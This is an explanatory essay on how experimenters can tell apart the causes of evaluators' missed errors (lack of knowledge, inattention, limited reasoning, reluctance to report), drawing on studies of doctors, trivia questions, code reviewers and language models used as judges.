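People often blame doctors' mistakes on faulty reasoning, and a retrospective review of 100 diagnostic errors attributed only about 3% to a lack of knowledge. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) tested whether knowledge protects doctors from one reasoning fault, availability bias, which is the tendency to favour whatever comes to mind most easily, such as a disease the doctor has just seen. Seventy internal medicine residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) at Erasmus MC, a hospital in Rotterdam, took part, and 62 completed the session as instructed. The researchers presented the session's three phases as unrelated studies.

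In the first phase, each resident read cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, and rated how likely that diagnosis was to be right. The researchers randomly gave some residents a set that included viral hepatitis and inflammatory bowel disease, and others a set that included a heart attack and Wernicke's encephalopathy, a brain disorder. Each set also had four filler cases.

In the second phase, all the residents diagnosed the same eight new cases. Four resembled diseases from one set and four from the other, but the correct diagnosis was always something else. Coeliac disease, for example, can look like inflammatory bowel disease. The researchers counted how often residents gave a first-phase disease as the diagnosis of a case that resembled it. Some would make that mistake even without having seen the disease in the first phase, so the four cases that resembled diseases from the set a resident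 had not seen served as a comparison.

The third phase measured the residents' knowledge. The screen named a disease and then showed 24 findings, such as symptoms and test results, one at a time. Half of the findings belonged to the disease, and the resident had at most two seconds to press a key for each. The score covered only the findings that distinguish the disease from its usual look-alikes. The researchers divided the residents at the median score into two groups of 31.

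| | Lower knowledge | Higher knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken first-phase diagnoses, out of 4 similar to the set seen | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| The same mistakes, out of 4 similar to the other set | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Seconds per case, similar to the set seen | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Seconds per case, similar to the other set | 74.4 | 76.9 |

After seeing a similar disease, residents who knew less about the distinguishing findings made the mistake nearly three times as often as those who knew more. Without that exposure, the groups hardly differed. Both groups spent the same time on each case, so the better-informed residents did not avoid the mistake by working longer. The groups also had similar years in practice and rated their experience with the diseases almost identically (2.41 and 2.43 out of 5), so those general measures would not have shown the difference in knowledge that the specific test did.

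The result depends on the difference between the groups. Across all 62 residents, seeing a similar disease did not reliably increase the mistakes, and the rise from 0.61 to 0.97 in the lower-knowledge group narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The evidence about knowledge is also correlational. The researchers randomized which diseases a resident saw first, but they measured knowledge rather than assigning it. A resident who knew more of the distinguishing findings might also have been a more careful reader, a better reasoner or more alert that day, and any of these could improve both the diagnoses and the test score. Equal time doesn't rule these out, since people can use the same 79 seconds well or badly. The right answer for every distinguishing finding was also "yes", so a resident who tended to press "yes" would look better informed. To show that knowledge makes the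 difference, experimenters have to teach it to some doctors and not others. Mamede and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which teaching physicians about the diseases reduced the bias.

Still, the third phase changes how we interpret the mistakes. Someone who saw only the answers would notice that doctors had seized on a disease they had just read about, and would probably blame their reasoning alone.

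### Missing an error despite knowing better

People can also pass the knowledge test and still miss the error. Psychologists call this *knowledge neglect*, and the Moses illusion is an example. The 52.3% rate in Erickson and Mattson's original 1981 study was an average over only four questions. According to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, 80% missed the error in the question about the ark, even though they had seen an example of a faulty question beforehand and later correctly answered "Who was it that took the animals on the Ark?"

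*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) tested what students knew as part of a larger experiment. Students at Carnegie Mellon University read 66 general-knowledge questions, some of them distorted by a similar but wrong name or word. They had to answer the sound questions and say "can't say" to the distorted ones. Afterwards they answered a plain question about each fact, such as who brought the animals into the ark, and got about 76% right. The researchers then analysed only the questions about facts each student had shown they knew. Students still answered 37% of the distorted ones as if nothing were wrong.

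The researchers randomly assigned other students to judge whether each question was distorted, without answering it. This group missed 38% of the distorted questions. They flagged more of them than the answering group did (62% against 40%), partly because the answering group often said "don't know", but they also flagged more of the sound questions (11% against 5%). These average rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 1.5 for the judging group and 1.4 for the answering group, with thresholds of about 0.5 and 0.9. Not having to answer made students readier to call a question distorted but not reliably better at telling which ones were. Kamas and colleagues reached the same conclusion using other measures of sensitivity and threshold.

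The students do not seem to have skipped the false word. In an earlier experiment, Reder and Kusbit showed the questions one word at a time, and people spent, if anything, longer on the false word when they missed the error than when they caught it. Kamas and colleagues also printed the critical word in capitals, but misses fell only from 32% to 27% on questions whose fact the students knew. The fact was not hard to retrieve either. Studying the facts beforehand made people's answers faster and more accurate but did not help them detect distortions.

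A different kind of prompt helped more. Kamas and colleagues asked another question just before the distorted one. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) lists the rates, again for known facts, in a table of results from two decades of such studies. Students missed 30% of distortions after a question about something that sets Moses apart from Noah ("What sea did Moses part?"), 41% after a question that fitted both men, and 42% after an unrelated question.

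Kamas and colleagues propose *partial matching* as the explanation. Readers compare a question with what they remember and accept it when enough features agree. Moses shares enough features with Noah to be accepted, but Nixon does not. On this account, having the right name in memory is not enough to catch the error unless the features that distinguish it from similar names are active during the comparison. The Erasmus test measured the same sort of feature for diseases.

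Students answering trivia questions in about five seconds are doing something very different from code review, so the rates will not carry over. Checking prose for errors is closer to code review, and the shortfall there was larger. The Conversation describes readers who checked a text sentence by sentence and caught about 30% of the errors, although they knew enough to catch at least 70%.

### What a passed test leaves open

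Some results suggest that people who passed the knowledge test miss errors through inattention, though this may not explain every miss. Büttner's table includes a Dutch study in which people whose instructions stressed accuracy missed 18.3% of distortions, while those told to balance accuracy and speed missed 32.9%. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that participants caught more errors when errors were more common. People evidently use more of what they know when they look harder or expect errors.

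Most participants in the Moses experiments, however, knew that some questions were faulty, looked for the fault, and read the word "Moses", so inattention doesn't explain their misses well. Limited reasoning explains them no better, because participants only had to notice that Moses is not Noah. Some may have sensed the problem. In *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025), people who fell for the illusion were less confident in their answers, even when they had little chance to think. This gives some reason to suspect the reporting threshold, because a person with a faint doubt may still answer "two".

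If an evaluator passes the question on links but misses the link flaw, lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The evaluator may still have failed at any other step between an error and a report, from reaching the line to judging the risk worth mentioning. Experimenters need a different kind of evidence to choose among these, such as whether a simple reminder to consider links gets the evaluator to report the flaw.

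### Measuring reasoning ability

Experimenters can treat reasoning in the same way, by measuring an ability and using it as a *covariate*, a characteristic they include in the analysis but do not assign. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review three changes to an unfamiliar text editor. They tested working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, by asking people to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Some of the defects were *delocalized*, meaning that a reviewer had to combine separate parts of the code to find them. For example, one call passed two values in the opposite order from the one the method's definition expected. Among the 45 people who took the memory test, scores had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the number of delocalized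 defects found and −0.01 with the number of other defects, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. This pattern fits the idea that the ability to hold several pieces of code in mind limits detection of some errors, but the association is modest, and review time predicted detection better. The memory test was also optional and came after the reviews had tired people, so fatigue or reluctance may have affected who took it and how they scored. Experimenters could give an ability test on an earlier day, since reviewers would learn nothing from it about the errors.

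### Before or after the review

Asking evaluators about a fact before they review the work can hint at the error. Someone who has just been asked whether abspath follows symbolic links is more likely to look for links when they see abspath in the code. Experimenters can hide the question among unrelated ones or ask it well in advance. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues asked general-knowledge questions two weeks before participants read stories containing errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". During a long gap, though, people may look up an answer or forget it.

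A review can change the answers on a knowledge test given afterward. In the experiments by Kamas and colleagues, the screen showed the correct response after every question. A student who had answered "two" learned that the right response was "can't say", and so had a reason to work out what was wrong with Moses before the knowledge test asked about the ark. Some students who passed may have remembered Noah only because of that feedback, in which case the 37% would partly reflect facts they could not recall when they answered the original questions. Mamede and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing the cases may similarly have brought back knowledge that the residents then used in the third phase.

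Reading an error can also affect a later knowledge test. Bottoms and colleagues found that failing to notice an error can damage people's later memory of the fact. If someone who knew that Edison invented the light bulb reads that Franklin did and then answers "Franklin" on the test, the experimenter will wrongly attribute their miss to a lack of knowledge.

Experimenters who can recruit enough people can measure both distortions by randomly giving half of the evaluators the test before the review and half after it. If the people tested first catch more of the errors, the test helped them. If the pass rates on the test differ, either the review or the time between test and review changed what people could answer. An easier alternative is to test a separate group from the same population that never sees the flawed material. Their answers show what share of such evaluators know the fact, but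 not whether a particular evaluator who missed the error knew it.

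## Giving warnings, hints and missing facts

Experimenters can test whether a fact would have led an evaluator to the error by supplying the fact and seeing whether the evaluator then reports the error. A knowledge test cannot show this. With *graded hints*, experimenters also try other kinds of help, in steps from a second look with no hint to the full explanation, to find the least help that works.

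### From a second look to the full explanation

Suppose an evaluator has missed the symbolic-link flaw in the file-access check. The experimenter could offer these hints in order and stop when the evaluator reports the flaw:

| Hint | What the experimenter tells the evaluator | Likely cause of the miss if this hint is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Second look | "Please go through the code again." | Inattention: the evaluator skimmed the line |
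| Warning | "The code contains an error." | Inattention, or a doubt that the evaluator had kept to themselves |
| Kind | "The error is a security flaw." | Inattention: the evaluator was not looking for security flaws |
| Place | "It is in the line that tests for '/safedir'." | Inattention: the evaluator had not examined that line properly |
| Missing fact | "The function abspath does not follow symbolic links." | Missing knowledge |
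| Full explanation | "A link inside '/safedir' can lead to a file elsewhere, and the test lets it through." | Limited reasoning |

An evaluator who needs the full explanation has not found the flaw, so the experimenter can only ask whether they now accept that it is one. The answer to a question such as "Suppose '/safedir/report' is a link to a password file. What does the test return?" is better evidence of limited reasoning. An evaluator who already had the missing fact and knew where to look, but saw the flaw only after this question, needed help with the inference. An evaluator who understands the full explanation and still objects may be right, for example because they know that nobody can create links on that server.

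Giving each evaluator every hint in turn can suggest why that person missed the error, but each hint also comes with another reading and more time. Someone who finds the error after the third hint might have found it by rereading without any hints. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning each evaluator one hint before a single review. They then learn what share of evaluators each hint helps, though not which ones.

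Separate groups can settle a question that planted errors left open. In the earlier example, 24% of evaluators caught the link flaw, either because only half knew how links work or because everyone knew but few thought of them. Either way, 80% of those with the facts and the right question in mind reported it. The two explanations predict different results for a reminder to consider symbolic links:

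| | Half know about links | Everyone knows, few think of them |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 24% | 24% |
| "Consider symbolic links" | 40% | 80% |
| "abspath does not follow symbolic links" | 80% | 80% |

Supplying only the fact would raise detection from 24% to 80% in both columns, although every evaluator in the right-hand column already had the fact. The increase alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the evaluators lacked it.

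### Separating the fact from the pointer

The fact works in the right-hand column because it draws attention to links. Any relevant fact does this, as does a knowledge question asked before the review. For example, "Grapefruit juice raises the amount of simvastatin in the blood" gives the evaluator pharmacological information, and it also points to one of the six sentences in the answer about the drug.

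Experimenters can measure the side effect with three controls. The first gives evaluators a true fact of similar length about the same passage that does not expose the error. For the file-access check, this could be that abspath removes ".." from an address. The second points to the passage without giving a fact. If either control helps as much as the relevant fact, the evaluators probably only needed to look at the line again. But neither mentions links, so an evaluator who knows about links but has not thought of them may still miss the flaw. The third control therefore reminds evaluators to consider links.

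The remaining control is to give the same help with clean items. A hint can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling flawed items from clean ones. Suppose a warning raises detection from 24% to 40%, and raises false alarms on clean items from 5% to 12%. Sensitivity (d') is about 0.9 both before and after, so the warning has only lowered the threshold for reporting an error.

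Experimenters could show some evaluators the file-access check with the link flaw and others the version with neither flaw, and tell all of them that abspath does not follow links and realpath does. Evaluators who understand this will object to the code that uses abspath and accept the code that uses realpath, while those who only take it as a sign that something is wrong will object to either version. The warning "the code contains an error" would be false for evaluators shown the version with neither flaw. "The code may contain an error" is true for everyone, but it is a weaker warning.

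### The 2021 input-validation experiment

Chromium OS reviewers missed far more input validation defects (errors in checking that outside data is safe to use) than they caught. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment to find out why. Of the 146 participants, 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience. The invitation described research on code review and did not mention security.

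Each participant reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers randomly gave 80 of them a version with an *SQL injection* flaw, in which the program builds a database query directly from what the user types, as in Fukui's specification. The other 66 received a version that doesn't check the range of a whole number the user enters, so someone can gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number. Both flaws come from trusting user input and are easy to repair, but SQL injection is a textbook attack with a recognizable pattern, while reviewers have to work out for themselves how someone could abuse the unchecked number. Both versions also contained a control error, a mistake in handling an unusual case, of a kind reviewers commonly check for.

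The session went as follows:

1. Participants reviewed the change.
2. The researchers revealed that the study was about security, defined a software vulnerability, and asked about the participants' security knowledge and habits.
3. They warned participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without giving its kind or place.
4. Participants could inspect the code again, unless they thought they had already found the vulnerability.
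5. The researchers showed everyone the vulnerability, explained it, and asked why they had found or missed it.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 | 14 |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |

The counts in the paper's table show that 65% of developers detected the SQL injection in the first review and 21% detected the unchecked quantity, but the text gives 18% for the latter. The paper also reports that developers were seven times more likely to detect the SQL injection. Seven is the odds ratio, and the detection rate was about three times as high.

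After the warning, 13 of the 28 people (46%) who had missed the SQL injection found it. Nobody had explained SQL injection to them in the meantime, so they must already have known enough to recognize it. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity, 7 (13%) found it. The groups are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the plausible ranges, roughly 30% to 64% and 7% to 25%, don't overlap.

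Of everyone who saw each flaw, the warning helped 16% of the SQL injection group and 11% of the quantity group, so misses that a warning could cure were about equally common for the two flaws. The groups differed much more in how many people never found the flaw, which was 19% for SQL injection and 68% for quantity.

The experiment doesn't show that the warning itself caused the 20 late discoveries. Nobody did a second review without a warning, so some participants may have benefited just from rereading. None of the 70 people who missed the control error in the first review reported it in the second, which counts against this explanation, but people hunting for a vulnerability had little reason to write down an ordinary bug. The warning also followed a definition and a set of questions about security, any of which could have jogged a participant's memory.

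The second inspection was also optional. The table counts everyone who missed the flaw the first time, including anyone who declined a second look, so it may understate how much a warning helps people who look again.

The experiment's biggest gap is that participants learned what kind of flaw it was, and where, only at the end, when they could no longer search for it. The 45 people who never found the unchecked quantity may have lacked knowledge, failed to work out what a negative number would do, or still been looking for the wrong kind of flaw. Giving one group the hint "check the numbers that users can enter" and directing another to the method containing the flaw would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

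### The reasons the reviewers gave

In the final step, participants who had still missed the unchecked quantity most often blamed a lack of attention (10 mentions) or a focus on other aspects of the code (9). Lack of knowledge or experience got only 6 mentions. These explanations fit poorly with the results, because a warning about a vulnerability should have helped more of these participants if they had only needed to pay attention to security.

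Several explanations could reconcile the two. The researchers had just shown these participants the answer, and once people know where a flaw is, they can easily think a closer look would have revealed it. This hindsight is a general weakness of debriefs. "Lack of attention" may also be accurate in a narrower sense than the warning addressed, because a reviewer who goes back to look for textbook attacks is still not looking for a number that should have a lower limit.

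Another 8 mentions came from people who had mistaken the control error for the vulnerability. The control error made the hint less effective for them, because anyone who believed they had already found the vulnerability was allowed to skip the second inspection. Experimenters who combine a control error with a warning therefore need to make the warning specific enough to rule out the control error, or confirm that the participant has found the control error and say that another problem remains.

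For SQL injection, the participants' explanations fit the results better. Those who found it after the warning mostly said they had needed a reminder to focus on security (13 mentions). Those who never found it mostly cited a lack of knowledge or experience (7 mentions, against 2 for overlooking details and 2 for reviewing other aspects). Three mentions came from people who had noticed the flaw in the first review but had not been confident enough to report it. For them, the warning confirmed a suspicion and so made them willing to report it, without changing their knowledge or attention.

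### An instruction compared with checklists

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, included the comparison group that the first experiment lacked. The researchers randomly divided 150 people into four groups before a single review, so nobody read the code an extra time. The code, which registered users for a website, had two flaws. It wrote sensitive user data to a log file when a database query failed, and it protected passwords with the outdated hash function MD5.

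One group received no special instruction. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. One of those three also had a general checklist with 22 items, and another had a checklist with only the seven items that applied to this code. Both checklists included items relevant to the two flaws.

| Help | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
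|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction gave no information about log files or MD5, yet it removed about half of the misses. Misses of the log flaw fell from 97% to 54%, and misses of the MD5 flaw from 79% to 39%. This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 2021 warning gave, because the instruction was assigned at random.

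However, the gain does not prove that inattention was the only cause of the misses, because the instruction also showed reviewers that comments on security were welcome. In the group without the instruction, one person had assumed that "there would be some separate security assessment", and three regarded detecting the MD5 flaw as outside their responsibility. Some of them may have suspected a problem and not reported it. The experiment had no clean version of the code, and Braz and colleagues did not report false alarms, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from a lower threshold for reporting a problem.

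Neither checklist did significantly better than the instruction. But with about 40 people in a group, the difference between 61% and 68% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so a useful benefit could have gone undetected. A few people also ignored the checklist or read it only after their review.

Participants' later explanations suggest why a checklist might add little. Those who had one and still missed the MD5 flaw mostly cited a lack of knowledge, and one had considered MD5 a good choice. Reviewers who think MD5 is safe need to be told that it no longer is, because a checklist item that only prompts them to examine the choice of algorithm won't correct that belief.

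Some reviewers found that fact themselves. In three mentions, participants described the checklist as a prompt to search for more information, and one participant had looked up the strength of MD5 on Google. When evaluators can consult references, a reminder may make up for missing knowledge as well as inattention. To tell these two causes apart, experimenters have to block or record such searches.

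Hints about the kind of error can also help people who know the subject thoroughly. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to judge a language model's answers to questions about papers they had written. The scientists first commented freely, then worked through a list of questions about types of error. All ten noticed misinterpretations of their papers without the list. But according to the study's table, one scientist noted invented citation details, such as wrong authors or page numbers, without the list, and eight did so with it, though the text names only five of the eight.

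The scientists probably didn't lack the knowledge to spot the errors, since the papers were their own. They apparently did not think to check the references. But the list always came second, and no one reread the answers without it, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of rereading. The errors also were not planted, so nobody knows how many the scientists missed even with the list.

### Reviewers who find very little with any help

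When the hints described so far worked, they did so by directing people who were able to find the error. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues tested stronger guidance on people who had trouble with the task itself in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (2022). Their 67 participants, developers at an outsourcing company in India, reviewed the same three text-editor code changes that Baum and colleagues had used to study working memory.

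The researchers randomly assigned participants to review code in one of three ways. Some reviewed it as they liked, and some had an 18-item checklist. The rest had a *guided checklist*, software that took them through the code class by class and method by method, highlighted each part, and showed only the questions relevant to it. Each step came close to a hint about the place and kind of error, but the software did not reveal which parts were faulty.

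On average, participants found 7.0% of the defects without guidance, 9.7% with the checklist and 7.3% with the guided checklist. The guided checklist did best on the shortest change, where the figures were 7%, 14% and 20%, but worst on one of the two longer changes. Participants found too few defects for the study to establish a clear difference between the groups. People using the guided checklist also took an average of 82 minutes, against 51 for those without guidance, so the extra time could explain any benefit.

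These results would be expected if the reviewers could not follow the code. Nearly three quarters of them did not regularly review code, and on the two longer changes they answered fewer than half of the questions about how the code worked. The right question about the right method will not help a reviewer who cannot tell what the method does. But 39 of the 67 reviewers had already worked for more than eight hours that day, so tiredness might also explain their scores.

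If participants find almost no errors under any condition, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It needs an easier condition, such as giving participants the full explanation or a much simpler defect of the same kind, to show that they could do the task at all.

### Withholding a fact on purpose

Experimenters can also withhold information that evaluators would otherwise have. Researchers who study debate as a way of supervising AI systems often do this. In a typical experiment, two debaters try to convince a judge of different answers to a question about a passage that only the debaters can read.

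Withholding a passage from judges creates a knowledge gap of known size, so no test is needed to find it. A second group of judges who can read the passage shows how well people do without the gap. If the second group answers nearly every question correctly and the first does poorly, the missing passage caused the first group's errors.

The conclusion does not carry over easily to people who check work for a living. A debate judge knows there is a passage they have not read, so they can demand quotations and discount unsupported claims. A reviewer who has never heard of symbolic links does not know that they are missing a relevant fact. A good debater also combines the hints again by supplying the relevant quotation, explaining why it matters, and urging the judge towards a verdict.

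Withholding a text also creates only the kind of gap that closes when the judge gets the text. A copy of a mathematical proof will not help a judge who cannot follow it. Experiments that hide a passage therefore model an evaluator who lacks information, and they may be a poor guide to one who lacks skill. To tell the two cases apart, experimenters can give some judges all the material. If those judges still make many mistakes, lack of skill is at least part of the cause.

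*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) included both conditions in a test of whether language models can judge an assistant's use of what a user has told it before. Each of the 403 scenarios has a long conversation, a final request, a sound reply, and a matched reply with one planted mistake. In one scenario, a user insists on a fully online degree but later decides that a partly online course would be fine. The flawed reply still considers only fully online courses.

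The models judged each reply separately. They could call it sound, object that it made too little use of what the user had said, or object that it used something that should not apply. A planted mistake generally counted as recognized only if the model raised the right objection.

For 50 of the scenarios, the researchers deleted the parts of the conversation that expressed the user's applicable wishes. As a control, they deleted the same number of unrelated turns instead. The rates are averages over five models:

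| Conversation shown to the model | Planted mistakes recognized | Sound replies called flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.4% | 12.4% |
| Without the relevant turns | 60.8% | 67.6% |
| Without as many unrelated turns | 62.8% | 14.4% |

Without the relevant turns, the models still caught about as many of the flawed replies, but they also objected to two thirds of the sound ones, so their objections were no longer evidence that they could tell good replies from bad. If the experiment had included only flawed replies, the missing information would have seemed to make almost no difference. Deleting unrelated turns changed little, so the shorter conversation does not explain the false alarms.

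Even with the complete conversation, the models failed to recognize about a third of the planted mistakes. They had all the information the benchmark required, so these failures had some other cause.

### Adding one fact for a model evaluator

Models are convenient subjects for this kind of experiment because a fresh run has no memory of the previous attempt. The experimenter can give a model the same work twice, once with a fact and once without, and change nothing else. A person who has reviewed some code remembers it, so the experimenter has to separate the effect of the hint from the effect of a second look. Comparing fresh runs of a model comes close to the definition of a cause as the smallest change that would have led the same evaluator to find the error. Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, the experimenter has to compare detection rates over many runs rather than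 single answers.

Liu and colleagues made one such comparison by marking the relevant turns in the complete conversation:

| Model | Mistakes recognized, no marking | Mistakes recognized, relevant turns marked |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5 | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0% | 35.2% |

Marking the relevant turns improved recognition by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points. If the models had mostly missed mistakes because they overlooked a remark early in a long conversation, the marking should have helped much more. Showing only the relevant turns also left recognition nearly unchanged, and the average false-alarm rate was 24.0%, compared with 12.5% for the marked full conversation. The researchers examined 50 of the false alarms from the shortened conversations and traced 78% to the missing context.

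Liu and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty is deciding what part the information should play in the reply. In people, this would be called limited reasoning. The pattern of errors supports this conclusion. When a reply ignored something the user had said, the models often made the opposite objection, that it had used something it should have left out. This happened in 26.6% of such judgments. In all 173 of them, the model's stated reasons cited real parts of the conversation but misjudged whether or how they applied. Stated reasons are weak evidence, however, since a model can write a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached the verdict.

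The marking also shows only where to look. No condition stated the fact outright, for example that the user no longer required an online course. If a model missed the mistake with the marking but recognized it when told the fact, it would have failed to interpret the conversation. If it missed the mistake even when told the fact, it would have failed at the last step, applying the user's wishes to the reply.

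Other ways of helping the models changed their threshold for reporting a mistake more than their judgment. When prompted to list the relevant evidence before giving a verdict, all four recognized more mistakes but also raised more false alarms. For Kimi K2.5, recognition rose from 66.5% to 71.0% and false alarms from 24.6% to 29.0%. The task became much easier when the models saw the sound and the flawed reply side by side, and they picked the better one 89% of the time. When they scored each reply separately, the sound one got the higher score in only 63% of pairs. A side-by-side comparison is a strong hint because the difference between two matched replies shows where to look.

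Experiments on models may not be a reliable substitute for experiments on people, which are slow and expensive. Two graduate students did the same task on 100 of the scenarios with the complete conversation, and they tended to miss different mistakes than the models did with the same information. The students recognized 94.4% of the replies that ignored something relevant, compared with 63.9% for the best of the four models. For replies that used something they should not have, the students recognized 56.3% and the best model 70.0%.

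A person and a model may miss the same error for different reasons. A model receives the whole text at once and does not skip a passage out of fatigue. It may know an obscure fact about MD5 that a human reviewer has never come across, yet fail to see that a child's peanut allergy matters at a gym's snack counter. A hint that helps one may therefore not help the other. To test this, experimenters would have to give people and models the same hints on the same items, but the students in this study never saw the marked conversations.

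## Changing the time and attention available

Any hint also prompts evaluators to look at the work again. Experimenters can isolate the effect of that second look by changing how long evaluators look, or where, without telling them anything about the error. An evaluator who finds the symbolic-link flaw after ten more minutes with the code and no reference material must already have known how links work.

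### What experimenters change and what they hold constant

Experimenters can change the time and attention available to evaluators in several ways. Each leaves the error and the evaluators' knowledge as they were, but can also change something the experimenters did not intend to.

| What the experimenters change | What they hold constant | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The work and the instructions | Stress, and how people divide their time |
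| Extension after the limit has passed | The person and the work | The evaluator may infer that the first answer was wrong |
| Enforced second pass | The person and the work | The same suspicion, plus memory of the first reading |
| Competing task, such as remembering numbers | The work and the time on the clock | Capacity for reasoning as well as attention |
| Pay for correct verdicts | The work and the time limit | The reporting threshold, if a wrong verdict costs money |
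| Order of presentation | The work and the total time | Fatigue, and what the evaluator has already read |

Knowledge stays constant only if evaluators cannot look things up, as OpenAI's contractors could during their fifty-minute reviews.

### Detection as a function of time

A simple model describes how detection grows with time:

p(t) = L(1 − exp(−bt))

Here p(t) is the share of errors that an evaluator has detected after t minutes on each piece of work, and L is the share the evaluator would detect with unlimited time. The rate b sets how quickly detection approaches L, and exp(x) means e raised to the power x. The model assumes that an error the evaluator can find has the same chance of being found in every minute until it is found.

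Two hypothetical evaluators each detect 45% of the errors in 10 minutes. The quick one has an L of 0.5 and a b of 0.23, and the steady one has an L of 0.9 and a b of 0.069.

| Minutes per piece of work | Quick evaluator | Steady evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 26% |
| 10 | 45% | 45% |
| 20 | 50% | 68% |
| 30 | 50% | 79% |

An experiment with a single 10-minute limit would find no difference between the quick evaluator and the steady one. But the quick evaluator has found nearly everything they can and needs a fact or help with an inference, while the steady one mainly needs more time. A 5-minute limit would make the quick evaluator look better. *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students* describes the same distortion in exams. Slow students do about as well as fast ones on average, but seem less capable if time runs out before they finish.

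Results at two limits, one twice as long as the other, are enough in principle to work out L. If the evaluator detects a share p₁ by the shorter limit and p₂ by the longer one, then

L = p₁² / (2p₁ − p₂)

For the steady evaluator at 10 and 20 minutes, this gives L = 0.45² / (0.90 − 0.675) = 0.9. The estimate is sensitive to sampling error. With 100 reviews at the 20-minute limit, chance could easily move the measured 67.5% to 60%, which would put L at 0.68, or to 75%, which would put it at an impossible 1.35. Experimenters therefore need to test several time limits, including one long enough for the curve to flatten.

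A flat curve can also mean that people stopped trying. Someone who gets bored after 12 minutes will find no more errors when given 30, even if they could, so experimenters have to record how much of the allowed time people use. They also need to include error-free items at every time limit, since a longer search may produce more false alarms as well as more detections.

Even a well-measured curve does not fully identify why an evaluator missed an error. Suppose the steady evaluator finds the link flaw in the twentieth minute. If they spent the extra time on a line they had skimmed, they missed the flaw earlier through inattention. If they spent it working out what a link inside "/safedir" would do, the cause was limited reasoning. To tell these apart, experimenters have to combine the extra time with other help, such as a pointer to the line.

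### Speed and thoroughness in medical diagnosis

Doctors are often told to slow down to avoid mistakes, so medical researchers have run many of the controlled trials on this question. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) tested that advice in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, using second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. They told some residents to be "careful, thorough, and reflective" with written cases and others to answer as quickly as possible. The careful group spent 30% more time on each case but was no more accurate.

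The result fits the idea that the residents were already near the flat part of the curve, where the remaining errors come from something other than haste. But a 30% increase in time is small. In the example above, going from 10 to 13 minutes would take the quick evaluator from 45% to 47% and the steady one from 45% to 53%. A trial needs hundreds of judgments to tell a gain of eight points from none, so in a smaller trial, a steady evaluator with too little time could look like one who has reached their limit.

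A large change to a time limit does not always change behaviour much. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainees in oral and facial surgery, gave one group 15 minutes for a set of cases and another group 30. The 30-minute group averaged 68 seconds per case and the 15-minute group 52. The group with more time made no fewer errors, but it left most of the extra time unused, so the trial is weak evidence of what 30 minutes of work would have achieved.

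*Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (ALQahtani, Rotgans and Mamede, 2016) found that internal medicine residents diagnosed written cases less accurately under time pressure, which came from a message after each case saying they were behind schedule. *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure* (ALQahtani, Rotgans and Mamede, 2018) investigated the mechanism in a randomized experiment that put 40 of 75 senior residents under time pressure. Those residents again diagnosed less accurately. They also reported more stress and came up with fewer possible diagnoses.

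The two sets of results are compatible if detection rises steeply with time at first and then levels off. Hurrying people would then make them miss more errors, while slowing them down would make little difference. Random assignment makes missing knowledge an unlikely explanation for the pressured group's extra errors, but it does not show whether residents overlooked findings in the case, had less capacity to reason while worried, or settled on an answer sooner because they thought they had to.

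Several other attempts to make doctors more accurate by slowing them down have failed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which neither slower conditions nor freedom from interruptions made emergency physicians and residents more accurate. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) let participants choose which diagnoses to reconsider, and concluded in their subtitle that "Taking a Second Look is Not Enough". They note that reflection helped in some earlier experiments where the experimenter controlled it. People who choose what to check will tend to skip the wrong answers they feel sure about, and an enforced second pass removes that choice.

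A review by Norman, Monteiro and colleagues found that training doctors to recognize their biases did not reduce errors, while teaching that reorganized their knowledge had small but consistent benefits. Similarly, in the Erasmus experiment, residents who knew the distinguishing findings made fewer mistakes in the same amount of time.

### Why recorded time is not a substitute for assigned time

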